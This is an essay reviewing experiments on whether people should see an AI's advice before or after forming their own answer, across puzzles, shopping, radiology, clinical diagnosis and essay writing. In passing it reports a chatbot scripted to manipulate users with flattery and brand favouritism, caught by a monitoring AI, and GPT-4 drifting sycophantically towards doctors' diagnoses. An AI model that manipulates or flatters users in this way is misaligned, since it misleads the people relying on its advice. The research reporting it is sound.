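Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, isolated the effect of answering first. Participants chose medicines for a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants had to find the medicine that matched the most symptoms. All the information was on the screen, so the task required logic but no medical knowledge.

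The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. An acceptable medicine earned half a point, so the AI scored 70%. It named an intermediate symptom as its reason, and players could check this reason against the rules. Overreliance here meant giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or only acceptable.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. The second turned red when it ran out, but going over the limit had no other consequence.

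| | Score, no clock | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Score, clock | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| AI-first | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Human-first | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, the order made no significant difference on any measure. Under time pressure, AI-first users overrelied more than human-first users and finished each alien case 14 seconds sooner, but scored about the same. Time pressure significantly increased overreliance among AI-first users. One explanation is that people start from the AI's answer and stop adjusting it when they run short of time.

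How much the 14 seconds matter depends on the queue. At those speeds, an AI-first player could treat about 29 aliens in a 20-minute shift, and a human-first player about 22. The AI-first player would earn roughly 22 points and lose 8 to mistakes, while the human-first player would earn 17 and lose 5. The better order depends on whether giving a patient the wrong medicine is worse than giving none.

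An earlier experiment with 159 people gave similar scores but different response times. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. In both kinds of block, human-first took about 17 seconds longer per alien and reduced overreliance by 14 points, though the difference in overreliance was not significant. People who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it was removed, so the researchers gave each person only one condition in the main experiment.

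In the human-first order, a deadline can limit the time people have to form their first answer or to revise it. Cao and colleagues, whose study Swaroop and colleagues describe, tested the two limits separately. Less time to form the first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, but less time to revise usually made them rely on it less. Hurried users may simply keep their first answer.

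Some people followed bad advice much more than others, and those who overrelied in this way in the first half of a session tended to do so again in the second. Swaroop and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis of people who worked under time pressure on a random mix of AI-first, human-first and unaided puzzles. On hard puzzles, the frequent overreliers scored 55% when they saw the AI's answer first and 70% when they answered first. The others scored about the same in either order and were faster when they saw the AI's answer first.

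If this held up, a designer could reserve the human-first order for the people and cases that need it. But the researchers identified the overreliers partly from their answers to these same puzzles, so that group's poor AI-first scores are unsurprising. It would also be difficult to choose the right people in advance, because need for cognition predicted overreliance only marginally, possibly because the puzzles were enjoyable enough to engage everyone.

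### Later tests of forcing

Later results have been mixed. Vejandla and colleagues (2025) tested three forcing designs on decisions about whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the three reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations produced in 373 participants. This was clearest among people low in need for cognition.

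Changing what the AI shows may work better for decisions of this kind. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports a 2022 experiment in which 516 non-experts and 438 clinicians read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency. They chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the men's race and religion at random. Biased recommendations swayed both non-experts and clinicians, but a flag that described the risk without recommending an action did not.

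Another approach is to leave gaps in the explanation to force people to think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, and both groups were given suggested solutions. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If effort itself protected people, one would expect partial explanations to reduce it more.

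*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit, and that forcing is one way to change that effort. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of its five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. A full explanation of a route through a network probably makes checking easy, but an estimate of how much carbohydrate a swap will save doesn't help people notice that the AI has overlooked the rice.

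Researchers have also studied AI output longer than a single suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o, by then an old language model. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step failed, some had to do both, and some just clicked a button to proceed.

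People who looked for assumptions overrelied least, and people who imagined failures overrelied most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked. The paper's abstract still recommends the assumptions exercise as the most effective at reducing overreliance.

In the paper's adjusted statistical model, the assumptions group has significantly lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. The model ranks the four groups in the exact reverse of their raw order. It also shows people as more accurate on the plans with errors, while the raw figures show them as less accurate. A reversed label in the model would explain both discrepancies, and the result would then support the exercise. The published evidence does not settle whether the exercise worked better than doing nothing.

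Participants' opinions did not predict which exercise worked. Those who did both exercises rated them as more helpful than those who did only one, but doing both did not significantly reduce overreliance.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing as a defence against a chatbot scripted to manipulate its users. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with the chatbot, which used tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. A separate AI monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, it showed some participants a warning and others a warning that required a written response.

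Without warnings, people complied with the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. Plain warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Adding the written response to the warnings gave 63.0% compliance, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments on an even lighter measure, a message before the task that the AI can be wrong.

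In the forcing step of the writing-plan and chatbot experiments, people had to reconsider AI output they had already seen. The results therefore don't count directly against the human-first order, in which people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. "Cognitive forcing" now covers so many different demands on users that the success or failure of one is little evidence about the others.

### An AI summary before or after the reviews

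Online shoppers routinely encounter a version of the AI-first order. Amazon, for example, places an AI summary of customer reviews before the reviews. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this order. Its 278 participants considered four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as purchases for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after reading the other.

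The researchers paired Amazon's real summary with a version that reversed each judgement in it, so that "fast autofocus" became "slow autofocus". This gave them matching positive and negative summaries, which sometimes agreed with the reviews and sometimes contradicted them.

The summary moved people's ratings of how they felt about the product in its own direction by an average of 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and 0.39 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, especially when they came first. When the summary and reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

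People also underestimated the summary's effect on them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had the larger influence in 27 to 28%. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether an AI affected their decision.

Wang and colleagues interpret the effect of position as anchoring. Another explanation is that a summary of reviews adds little for someone who has just read some. They measured a source's influence by how much people changed their rating immediately after reading it, which would reflect this redundancy as well as any anchoring. This measure also does not show how much the first source still affected the final rating. The task had no correct answer, so the experiment can show that an early summary has more influence but not that it leads to worse purchases.

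### Small stakes and planted mistakes

Participants in these experiments have little reason to think hard. Buçinca and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work, plus a $3 bonus for the best performer in each batch. They excluded 49 of 260 recruits for repeatedly removing ingredients that were not on the plate. People with more to lose might check the AI more carefully whatever the order, in which case the order would matter less.

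In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave describe what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's reasoning as their own. Shimabukuro (2026), summarizing their results, reports that paying people for accuracy raised the share of wrong AI answers they overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. But even with payment and feedback, people's accuracy was 44 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Low stakes therefore explain some of the overreliance in online experiments, but probably not most of it.

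The planted mistakes are a more serious problem for anyone choosing an order, because the human-first order gains its advantage on the cases where the AI is wrong. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, a third of the criminal cases and three of the five writing plans. Researchers need that many errors to measure overreliance in a quarter of an hour. In the meal experiment, where the AI was right 75% of the time, the gains and losses from forcing roughly cancelled. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the 19-point gain would apply to one meal in twenty and the 5-point loss to the other nineteen, for a net loss of almost four points.

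Other features of these tasks reduce the benefit of the human-first order. A person's own answer is most valuable when it draws on something the AI doesn't know, but in the alien puzzles everything is on the screen, so participants know nothing relevant that the AI doesn't. The puzzles also require everyone to think deliberately, so there may be little automatic acceptance of the AI's answers for the order to interrupt. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike when using risk assessments, but a radiologist brings far more knowledge to a chest X-ray than either group brings to a defendant's file.

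Short experiments also cannot show whether people would keep answering first if they had a choice. Paid participants do so because they cannot continue otherwise. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, a researcher named Riva suggests that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate the extra effort, while consumers typically abandon systems that demand effort, no matter how much it would improve their decisions. Professionals who have to enter a provisional answer for every case could also learn to enter careless ones, and would then be following the human-first order in name only.

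## Trials with doctors and radiologists

In most trials so far, doctors who saw the AI's advice first were about as accurate as those who answered first, or more accurate. In most of these trials, the AI was at least as accurate as the doctors it advised. Professionals might have been expected to gain more than laypeople from answering first, because this order is meant to protect a person's first answer, and a doctor's is usually more valuable than an online participant's.

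### Veterinary radiologists who kept their first answers

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist reviewed the same 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings on every image as present or absent. Eleven worked AI-first and eight human-first. The AI, which Mars was considering using, gave a confidence figure for each finding and put a red triangle next to those it rated at 60% or more. Human-first radiologists saw the figures and triangles only after they had finished marking the image and clicked a button.

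When the AI flagged a finding, AI-first radiologists reported it 71% of the time and human-first radiologists 65%. Some of those findings would have been obvious without a flag, so the researchers also compared findings just above the 60% threshold with findings just below it. At the threshold, the share reported jumped by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and by 11 in the human-first group. The flags can explain little of the human-first jump, because radiologists in that group had nearly always settled their answers before seeing the flags. The 13-point difference between the jumps is therefore a better estimate of how much the flags increased reporting in the AI-first group.

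Human-first radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, and only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. These changes could move accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, so the group was almost exactly as accurate as it would have been with no AI.

The human-first group would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more often. The reference diagnoses came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists. The AI matched these diagnoses on 94% of findings, compared with 90% for the human-first group. That group's final answers agreed with the AI's on 89% of findings, so the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements.

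The AI-first group scored 91%, which was not significantly better than the human-first group. Overall accuracy is a blunt measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%. On the findings that radiologists rarely dispute, when the AI was right, AI-first radiologists were right 96% of the time and human-first radiologists 94%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If the AI was about as accurate on these findings as on the rest, the AI-first order gained nearly two percentage points of accuracy from the AI's right answers and lost a quarter of a point from its wrong ones.

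The order mattered less for findings that need immediate care, where mistakes are dangerous. The two groups accepted 67% and 65% of these flagged findings, compared with 76% and 65% of the others. Radiologists may examine the urgent findings closely whatever the AI shows them. The researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs repeating.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although the slowest radiologist took about six times as long as the fastest. Human-first radiologists found the AI useful on 17% of images and AI-first radiologists on 36%. The AI-first group also said more often that they would consult a colleague when they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged (22% of cases against 9%). If they did so in practice, the colleague could catch some of the mistakes that seeing the AI's answer first causes. However, some of the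 19 radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals could have produced this difference.

An earlier study with human patients had a similar result. Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?* reports that Barinov and others had three radiologists read 500 breast ultrasound images in both orders. Their accuracy changed much less from its unaided level when they saw the AI's output after their own reading than when they saw it with the image. A company that tests its software only in the first order could therefore underestimate how much it will influence doctors who see its output with the image, for better or worse.

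### Doctors working with GPT-4

The veterinary radiologists got flags and percentages, but a language model can also give reasons and answer questions, which might persuade doctors to reopen a finished diagnosis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model, and an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

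The 27 AI-first doctors pasted each case into the system and read its analysis before answering. The 43 human-first doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and either revised or kept their answers. Both groups could also see a table comparing their views with the AI's and discuss the case with the AI, so both orders included some joint work.

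AI-first doctors scored 85% on average and human-first doctors 82%, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it cannot establish that the orders are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first, so any human-first advantage on these cases is probably small.

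AI-first doctors did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. These are the decisions that would affect a patient, but they carry only four of the 19 marks for each case, so the gap is about a third of a mark. This was also one of several secondary comparisons, and the lower end of its confidence interval is 1.1 points. Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

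The human-first doctors recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's advice, so their scores can be compared before and after it. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 human-first cases and fell in 12 (8%), nearly always by a single mark. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these doctors were clearly willing to revise their answers. The AI-first doctors recorded no answers before seeing the advice, so it is not known how often the AI misled them.

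AI-first doctors took 631 seconds per case and human-first doctors took 688, but the difference was not significant. Six human-first doctors did not follow the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. Excluding these six increased the difference to 92 seconds and made it significant.

#### An AI that had seen the doctor's answer

In the human-first order, the doctor's answers influenced the AI's, a side effect that older systems could not have. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written. To check whether it did, they sampled 58 cases, half from each group, and compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the three that a human-first doctor had given for the same case. The AI's list contained all three in 48% of cases in the human-first group, where it had received those answers, and in 3% of cases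 in the AI-first group, where it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

The AI listed five diagnoses, so a list that repeated the doctor's three had room for only two new ones. The AI's agreement is also poor evidence that the doctor is right. This drift towards the user's view is a form of sycophancy, and it appears in other models too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 test of 21 models, found that misleading input from a clinician made every model less likely to rank the right diagnosis in its top three, while expert input made every model more likely to do so. In this trial, the AI received the case and the doctor's answer in the same message, so the human-first order kept the doctor's judgement independent but not the AI's. A designer can avoid this problem by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's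 answer.

#### How far the result carries

Written cases give the AI an advantage because they include the history, examination and test results. A doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and may notice things that never reach the record. In these written cases, the doctors knew little about the patient that the AI did not, so there was much less reason to protect their first answers from its influence.

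The 75% for doctors without AI is the average of the human-first doctors' provisional answers, not the score of a separate group. These doctors knew they would get a second attempt, so they may not have tried their hardest. But doctors in an earlier trial with the same cases and no AI had a median score of 74%, so the baseline is probably about right.

The paper gives three figures for the AI alone, all based on a sample of 30 of its answers: 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. Whichever figure is used, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who had its help, though the difference was not significant. Under the break-even rule, a more accurate model would probably strengthen the case for AI-first.

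### The largest advantage for AI-first

The strongest result for AI-first comes from two Italian experiments in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). In the first, 12 radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans, half of them AI-first and half human-first. A simulated AI was right on 80% of the scans. For half the scans in each order, it also showed a heatmap of the regions that had supposedly influenced its answer.

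In the second experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. This time each person worked in only one order. They answered once with the AI's diagnosis and again after reading an explanation. The researchers had made 40% of the explanations wrong or irrelevant.

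| Readers | Unaided | Human-first | AI-first | Human-first with explanation | AI-first with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, less specialised | 77% | 84% | 81% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee MRI, more specialised | 81% | 85% | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 83% | 67% | 82% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 82% | 69% | 82% |

AI-first was significantly more accurate in both experiments, but in the knee experiment the whole advantage came from the scans with heatmaps. On those scans, human-first accuracy dropped below what the radiologists managed unaided. Without heatmaps, the less specialised radiologists did slightly better human-first and the others did equally well in either order. Cabitza and colleagues found that human-first readers followed the AI more when it came with a heatmap, whether the AI was right or wrong. So recording an answer first does not reliably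 protect people from overreliance, and they can abandon a correct diagnosis when shown persuasive but uninformative evidence.

The ECG result is much larger and harder to explain. AI-first experts beat human-first experts by 14 points. Because the experts and the AI were about equally accurate, the order should have made little difference, and any benefit should have gone to the more selective order.

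The AI-first novices' score of 83% is even stranger. It equals between 16 and 17 of the 20 ECGs, and the AI was right on only 14. Even if these novices accepted every correct suggestion, they must also have solved about 43% of the six cases where the AI was wrong. Unaided novices solved a similar share of all cases, 45%. The AI-first novices would therefore have followed the AI whenever it was right and almost ignored it whenever it was wrong, which no other group in these studies came close to doing. Perhaps the six cases were easy, or the AI's mistakes were obvious. The AI-first group may also have been better at reading ECGs, which the data cannot rule out because its members never answered unaided.

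Cabitza and colleagues suggest that human-first readers defend a diagnosis they have already made, and relax when the AI agrees with it. AI-first readers, they think, replace their own gut reaction with the AI's suggestion and then examine it deliberately. This could explain why human-first experts improved by only two points, but neither experiment tested it. The researchers also point out that doctors, unlike most online participants, are used to computer suggestions, since even cheap ECG machines offer automatic readings.

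Despite their results, the researchers recommend using the human-first order when a hospital introduces an AI system and at regular intervals afterwards. Doctors' provisional answers would show whether the AI is improving decisions and whether the doctors' own skills are slipping.

### Finding lung nodules

Radiologists have compared the two orders for longer, in the search for lung nodules, which are small spots on a CT scan that may be early cancers. These studies mostly report *sensitivity*, the share of real nodules that readers find, and *specificity*, the share of healthy cases that they correctly clear. Marking more spots tends to raise sensitivity and lower specificity.

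*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 studies. In the six that reported reading times, radiologists took 11 to 30% less time than without AI when they saw the AI's marks with the scan, and 11 to 26% more time when they read the scan first and then checked the marks. Only two studies compared the orders directly, and in those, radiologists who read the scan first found about two percentage points more of the nodules. Ewals and colleagues still consider it more practical to show the marks with the scan because radiologists have full schedules.

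This small human-first advantage may be due to the task. A radiologist who overlooked a nodule can add it to the report when the software points it out, without rejecting any earlier reasoning. She has also read the whole scan before any marks can draw her eye. To revise a diagnosis, however, she has to decide that she misinterpreted the evidence.

The time figures look less secure in light of a newer analysis. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled the time differences in seconds. Human-first use added 78 seconds per scan across three studies, with a confidence interval from 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. AI-first use saved 11 seconds across two studies, but the interval runs from about eight minutes saved to about eight minutes added, so the estimate is almost useless. The studies date from 2010 to 2022,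 and some used software that predates modern AI.

AI assistance raised sensitivity by about 14 percentage points in the three studies that Singh and colleagues could pool. They also list results separately for human-first and AI-first studies, but readers found 21 to 74% of nodules unaided in the human-first studies, compared with 64 to 72% in the AI-first studies. Because these unaided detection rates differ so much, the results cannot show which order helps more.

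Most of these studies report more on the benefits of AI-first marks than on their harms. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung cancer screening research, found that AI-first marks raised trained radiologists' sensitivity but lowered their specificity. In the two studies that measured cancer detection, sensitivity rose by 3 to 7 points and specificity fell by 6 to 8. Few people who attend screening have lung cancer, so these changes would produce many more extra false alarms than extra cancers detected.

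Showing radiologists the AI's marks first does not always save time either. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI assistance slowed a junior radiologist from a median of 107 seconds per scan to 122, and a senior one from 89 to 103. Radiologists have to check each mark, so the time saved probably depends on how many marks the software makes and how many are wrong.

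### Why pathologists moved and veterinary radiologists did not

One recent experiment appears to contradict the finding that specialists barely respond to an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They report an average weight of advice of 0.51, well above the usual 0.37. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, changed their answers in 5% of their disagreements with the AI.

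The two studies measured different things. The pathologists made their unaided estimates two weeks before the aided ones. In the second round they saw each image together with the AI's figure and gave a fresh answer, so they were working AI-first. They had no recent answer on the screen to defend, and few would have remembered their earlier estimate for a particular image. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, had finished their diagnoses moments before the AI advised them.

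The gap of two weeks also makes the 0.51 hard to interpret. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same figure, even without advice, and Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight that counts every change as positive:

relative weight = |aided − unaided| / (|aided − AI| + |aided − unaided|)

Suppose a pathologist estimates 40% alone, the AI says 60%, and two weeks later the pathologist says 30%. The estimate has moved away from the AI's, so the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5. The relative weight is 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25. Even a pathologist who ignored the AI would have an average relative weight of about 0.5 if their second estimate typically fell as far from their first as from the AI's.

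A regression in the same paper gives similar weights, 0.55 for the pathologist's earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. These weights don't solve the problem, because the estimate of an AI that is often roughly right will help predict a pathologist's second estimate even if the pathologist never looks at it. The experiment also had no group that repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how much people change their minds on their own. The AI probably did influence the pathologists, since their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown, but how much it influenced them is much less certain.

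The form of the answer also affects how many revisions a trial records. Pathologists gave percentages, which can shift a little, while the veterinary radiologists' revisions counted only if they switched between "present" and "absent". A radiologist who thinks a finding is 20% likely and moves halfway towards an AI's 70% reaches 45%, and would probably still mark it absent. Rosbach and colleagues provide a partial check, because one common method of DNA sequencing needs about 25% tumour cells, so each percentage can also be classed as above or below that threshold. Pathologists switched to the AI's side of the threshold in only 67 of 560 aided estimates. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and introduced one in 38 (7% of all aided estimates). The AI therefore reduced the average error in the percentages but caused more mistakes than it corrected about whether a sample had enough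 tumour cells for sequencing.

The veterinary radiologists were also stubborn because they had little reason to doubt themselves. They were about 90% accurate at this routine work, and had to go back over 33 findings to identify the few worth changing. Roughly half of the AI's flags were false alarms, so checking them must often have felt like wasted effort.

Doctors behave quite differently in the human-first order when cases are beyond their expertise. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested junior hormone specialists on 82 difficult rare-disease cases. Working alone, junior specialists put the right diagnosis first in 35% of cases. The AI, a language model that searches the medical literature, did so in 57%. Five specialists diagnosed the cases first and then read the AI's output. They corrected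 35 to 47% of their wrong diagnoses and ended with the right diagnosis in 48 to 56% of cases.

Three other junior specialists and three residents worked AI-first and did about as well, getting 45 to 62% of cases right. But they agreed with the AI less than the human-first group did, the reverse of what happened with the veterinary radiologists. Either the doctor or the AI was right, but not both, in 12 to 37% of the AI-first doctors' cases and 6 to 15% of the human-first doctors'.

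Huang and colleagues think that doctors are strongly swayed by advice that arrives after they make a diagnosis, but use advice given during the work as one more source of ideas. Individual habits could also explain the difference, because the groups had only five and six people and only one group included residents. The evidence that human-first doctors revise their diagnoses is stronger, because all five specialists did so many times. A doctor who has guessed at a rare disease may recognise the right name on reading it, and has little attachment to the guess. This fits Yaniv's finding that less-informed people give advice more weight. It suggests that human-first users ignore an AI mainly when they are confident, which is sensible if they are better than the AI but harmful if they wrongly believe they are.

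### Novices and experts

Less experienced doctors generally move further towards the AI. Among the pathologists, each step up a four-step scale of experience lowered the relative weight by 0.06. Human-first advice raised the ECG novices' accuracy by 18 points and the experts' by two. The AI was 25 points more accurate than the novices were unaided, but only four points more accurate than the experts. In the trial with GPT-4, however, adjusting for the doctors' level of training did not change the results.

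Novices often have good reason to follow the AI, because it is more likely to outperform a novice than an expert, but they also find its mistakes harder to recognise. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. When using the AI, they were told to look at its marks before the original images. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one false alarm, such as a normal loop in a blood vessel.

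In places where the software raised a false alarm, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm 63% of the time without the AI, but only 23% of the time with it. For three moderately experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 60% to 47%, which was not a significant change, and for three very experienced ones it stayed at 63%. The least experienced radiologists also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false alarms when they used the AI, compared with 9 when they did not.

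The same marks raised the novices' sensitivity from 69% to 100%, so they found 11 more of the 36 aneurysms they had the chance to find. The AI-first order also led them to make 12 unnecessary MRI recommendations, but most doctors would accept that exchange in this set of scans. It would be much worse in ordinary practice, because the researchers had picked scans so that half contained a real aneurysm and no false alarm. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of aneurysms at about 2%, so false alarms would usually outnumber real findings.

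No one in this experiment worked human-first, so it does not show whether recording an answer first would have protected the novices from the false alarms. Doing so might also have made them miss some of the 11 aneurysms, if they had kept their first readings as the veterinary radiologists did. The very experienced radiologists had less to gain or lose either way, because they already found 94% of the aneurysms unaided. Seeing the marks first mainly saved them about 36 seconds per scan.

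## Experiments on essays, ideas and writing

A radiologist who sees the AI's marks first still has the whole scan and a fixed question to answer. Someone writing an essay or a report also has to decide which sources to read, which arguments matter and what to leave out. If an AI supplies the first list of arguments, the writer may never think of the ones it omits, even when everything on the list is true. Overreliance is usually defined as following the AI when it is wrong, which doesn't cover this loss. The break-even rule can't be applied either, because it needs AI answers that researchers can sort into right and wrong. Researchers who study longer work therefore count arguments or ideas, check how many also appear in the AI's text, test what people remember, or ask readers to rate the result.

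Psychologists call the narrowing of ideas around an example *fixation*. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews mixed findings on it. Kohn and Smith found that seeing other people's ideas during a brainstorm made participants' own ideas less varied, but Kulkarni and others found that early and repeated exposure to examples improved creative work.

### A council decision in ten or thirty minutes

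In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 online participants to play members of a city council. A company had contaminated the town's water and offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to accept or reject the offer and justify their decision in an essay, using only seven documents. These included a leaked estimate of the cleanup cost, a campaign group's pamphlet, a government brochure on the chemical, and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

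A chatbot running GPT-4o, now an old model, had all seven documents and answered questions about them. It was available for the first third of the session (early), throughout, for the final third (late), or never, and participants knew their condition in advance. About half had 10 minutes and the rest had 30.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and comment on a source's reliability. It lost a point for each fabrication, repetition or writing error. An AI model marked the essays. One of the researchers also marked those of 100 participants by hand, and agreed with the model about 95% of the time on whether an essay contained a given argument.

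| | Early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Valid arguments, 10 minutes | 3.72 | 3.26 | 2.58 | 3.03 |
| Valid arguments, 30 minutes | 4.56 | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.12 |
| One-sidedness, 10 minutes | 3.13 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 2.49 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
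| Documents recalled, 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Documents recalled, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

People who started with the chatbot wrote better essays than those who started without it when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. The interaction between chatbot access and time was highly significant, so the effect of the order depended on how long people had. Comparisons between individual groups gave weaker evidence. With 10 minutes, the groups with early access and access throughout both scored significantly higher than the group with late access, but neither scored significantly higher than the group without a chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly in essay score.

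A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the loss at 30 minutes is nevertheless real. Together, the early and throughout groups scored about 1.2 points lower on average than the late and never groups, a gap nearly three times its standard error. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results.

Extra time also helped some groups much more than others. Twenty more minutes added 3.9 points for the late group and 3.0 for the group without a chatbot, but only 1.2 for the throughout group and 0.7 for the early group. If scores rose steadily between the two time limits, early access would be better than no access only up to about 19 minutes, and better than late access only up to about 22. Two time limits aren't enough to tell whether the rise was steady. In a pilot without a limit, people took 20 minutes on average,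 which is close to both of these times, so the order might make little difference to people who work on this task at their own pace.

In the alien puzzles, time pressure increased overreliance among AI-first users, but the two orders had similar scores. In the council task, time pressure reversed which order scored higher. One likely reason is that reading seven documents takes up much of a 10-minute session, while a chatbot can summarise them in seconds.

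### What people did after starting with the chatbot

Among participants who had 30 minutes and could use the chatbot throughout, the chatbot gave each person 6.7 valid arguments on average, but their essays contained only 4.4. Essays by people without the chatbot contained 5.1. The participants with the chatbot could have raised their scores by including every argument it gave them, but they left some out and found few others to add.

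People who started with the chatbot also went back to the sources less. With 30 minutes, the throughout group opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for the group without a chatbot. When participants later summarised the documents from memory, the throughout group recalled significantly less than the group without a chatbot. The early group also recalled less, but the difference was not quite significant. The throughout group also correctly judged the trustworthiness of fewer documents (34% against 44%), though Zhi and colleagues advise caution about this small effect.

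Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that did not appear in the chatbot's replies. The extra 20 minutes added 2.10 such arguments for people without a chatbot and 1.80 for the late group, but 0.28 for the early group and 0.07 for the throughout group. They suggest that people who began with the chatbot became anchored to their initial thoughts.

This count probably exaggerates the effect. The more a chatbot writes, the more likely it is to mention an argument that the person would have found anyway. Its replies to the throughout group contained almost twice as many valid arguments in 30 minutes as in 10. For people without a chatbot, every argument counts as their own. The total number of arguments avoids this problem and shows the same pattern, but weaker. Extra time added about one argument for people who started with the chatbot and between two and three for the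 others.

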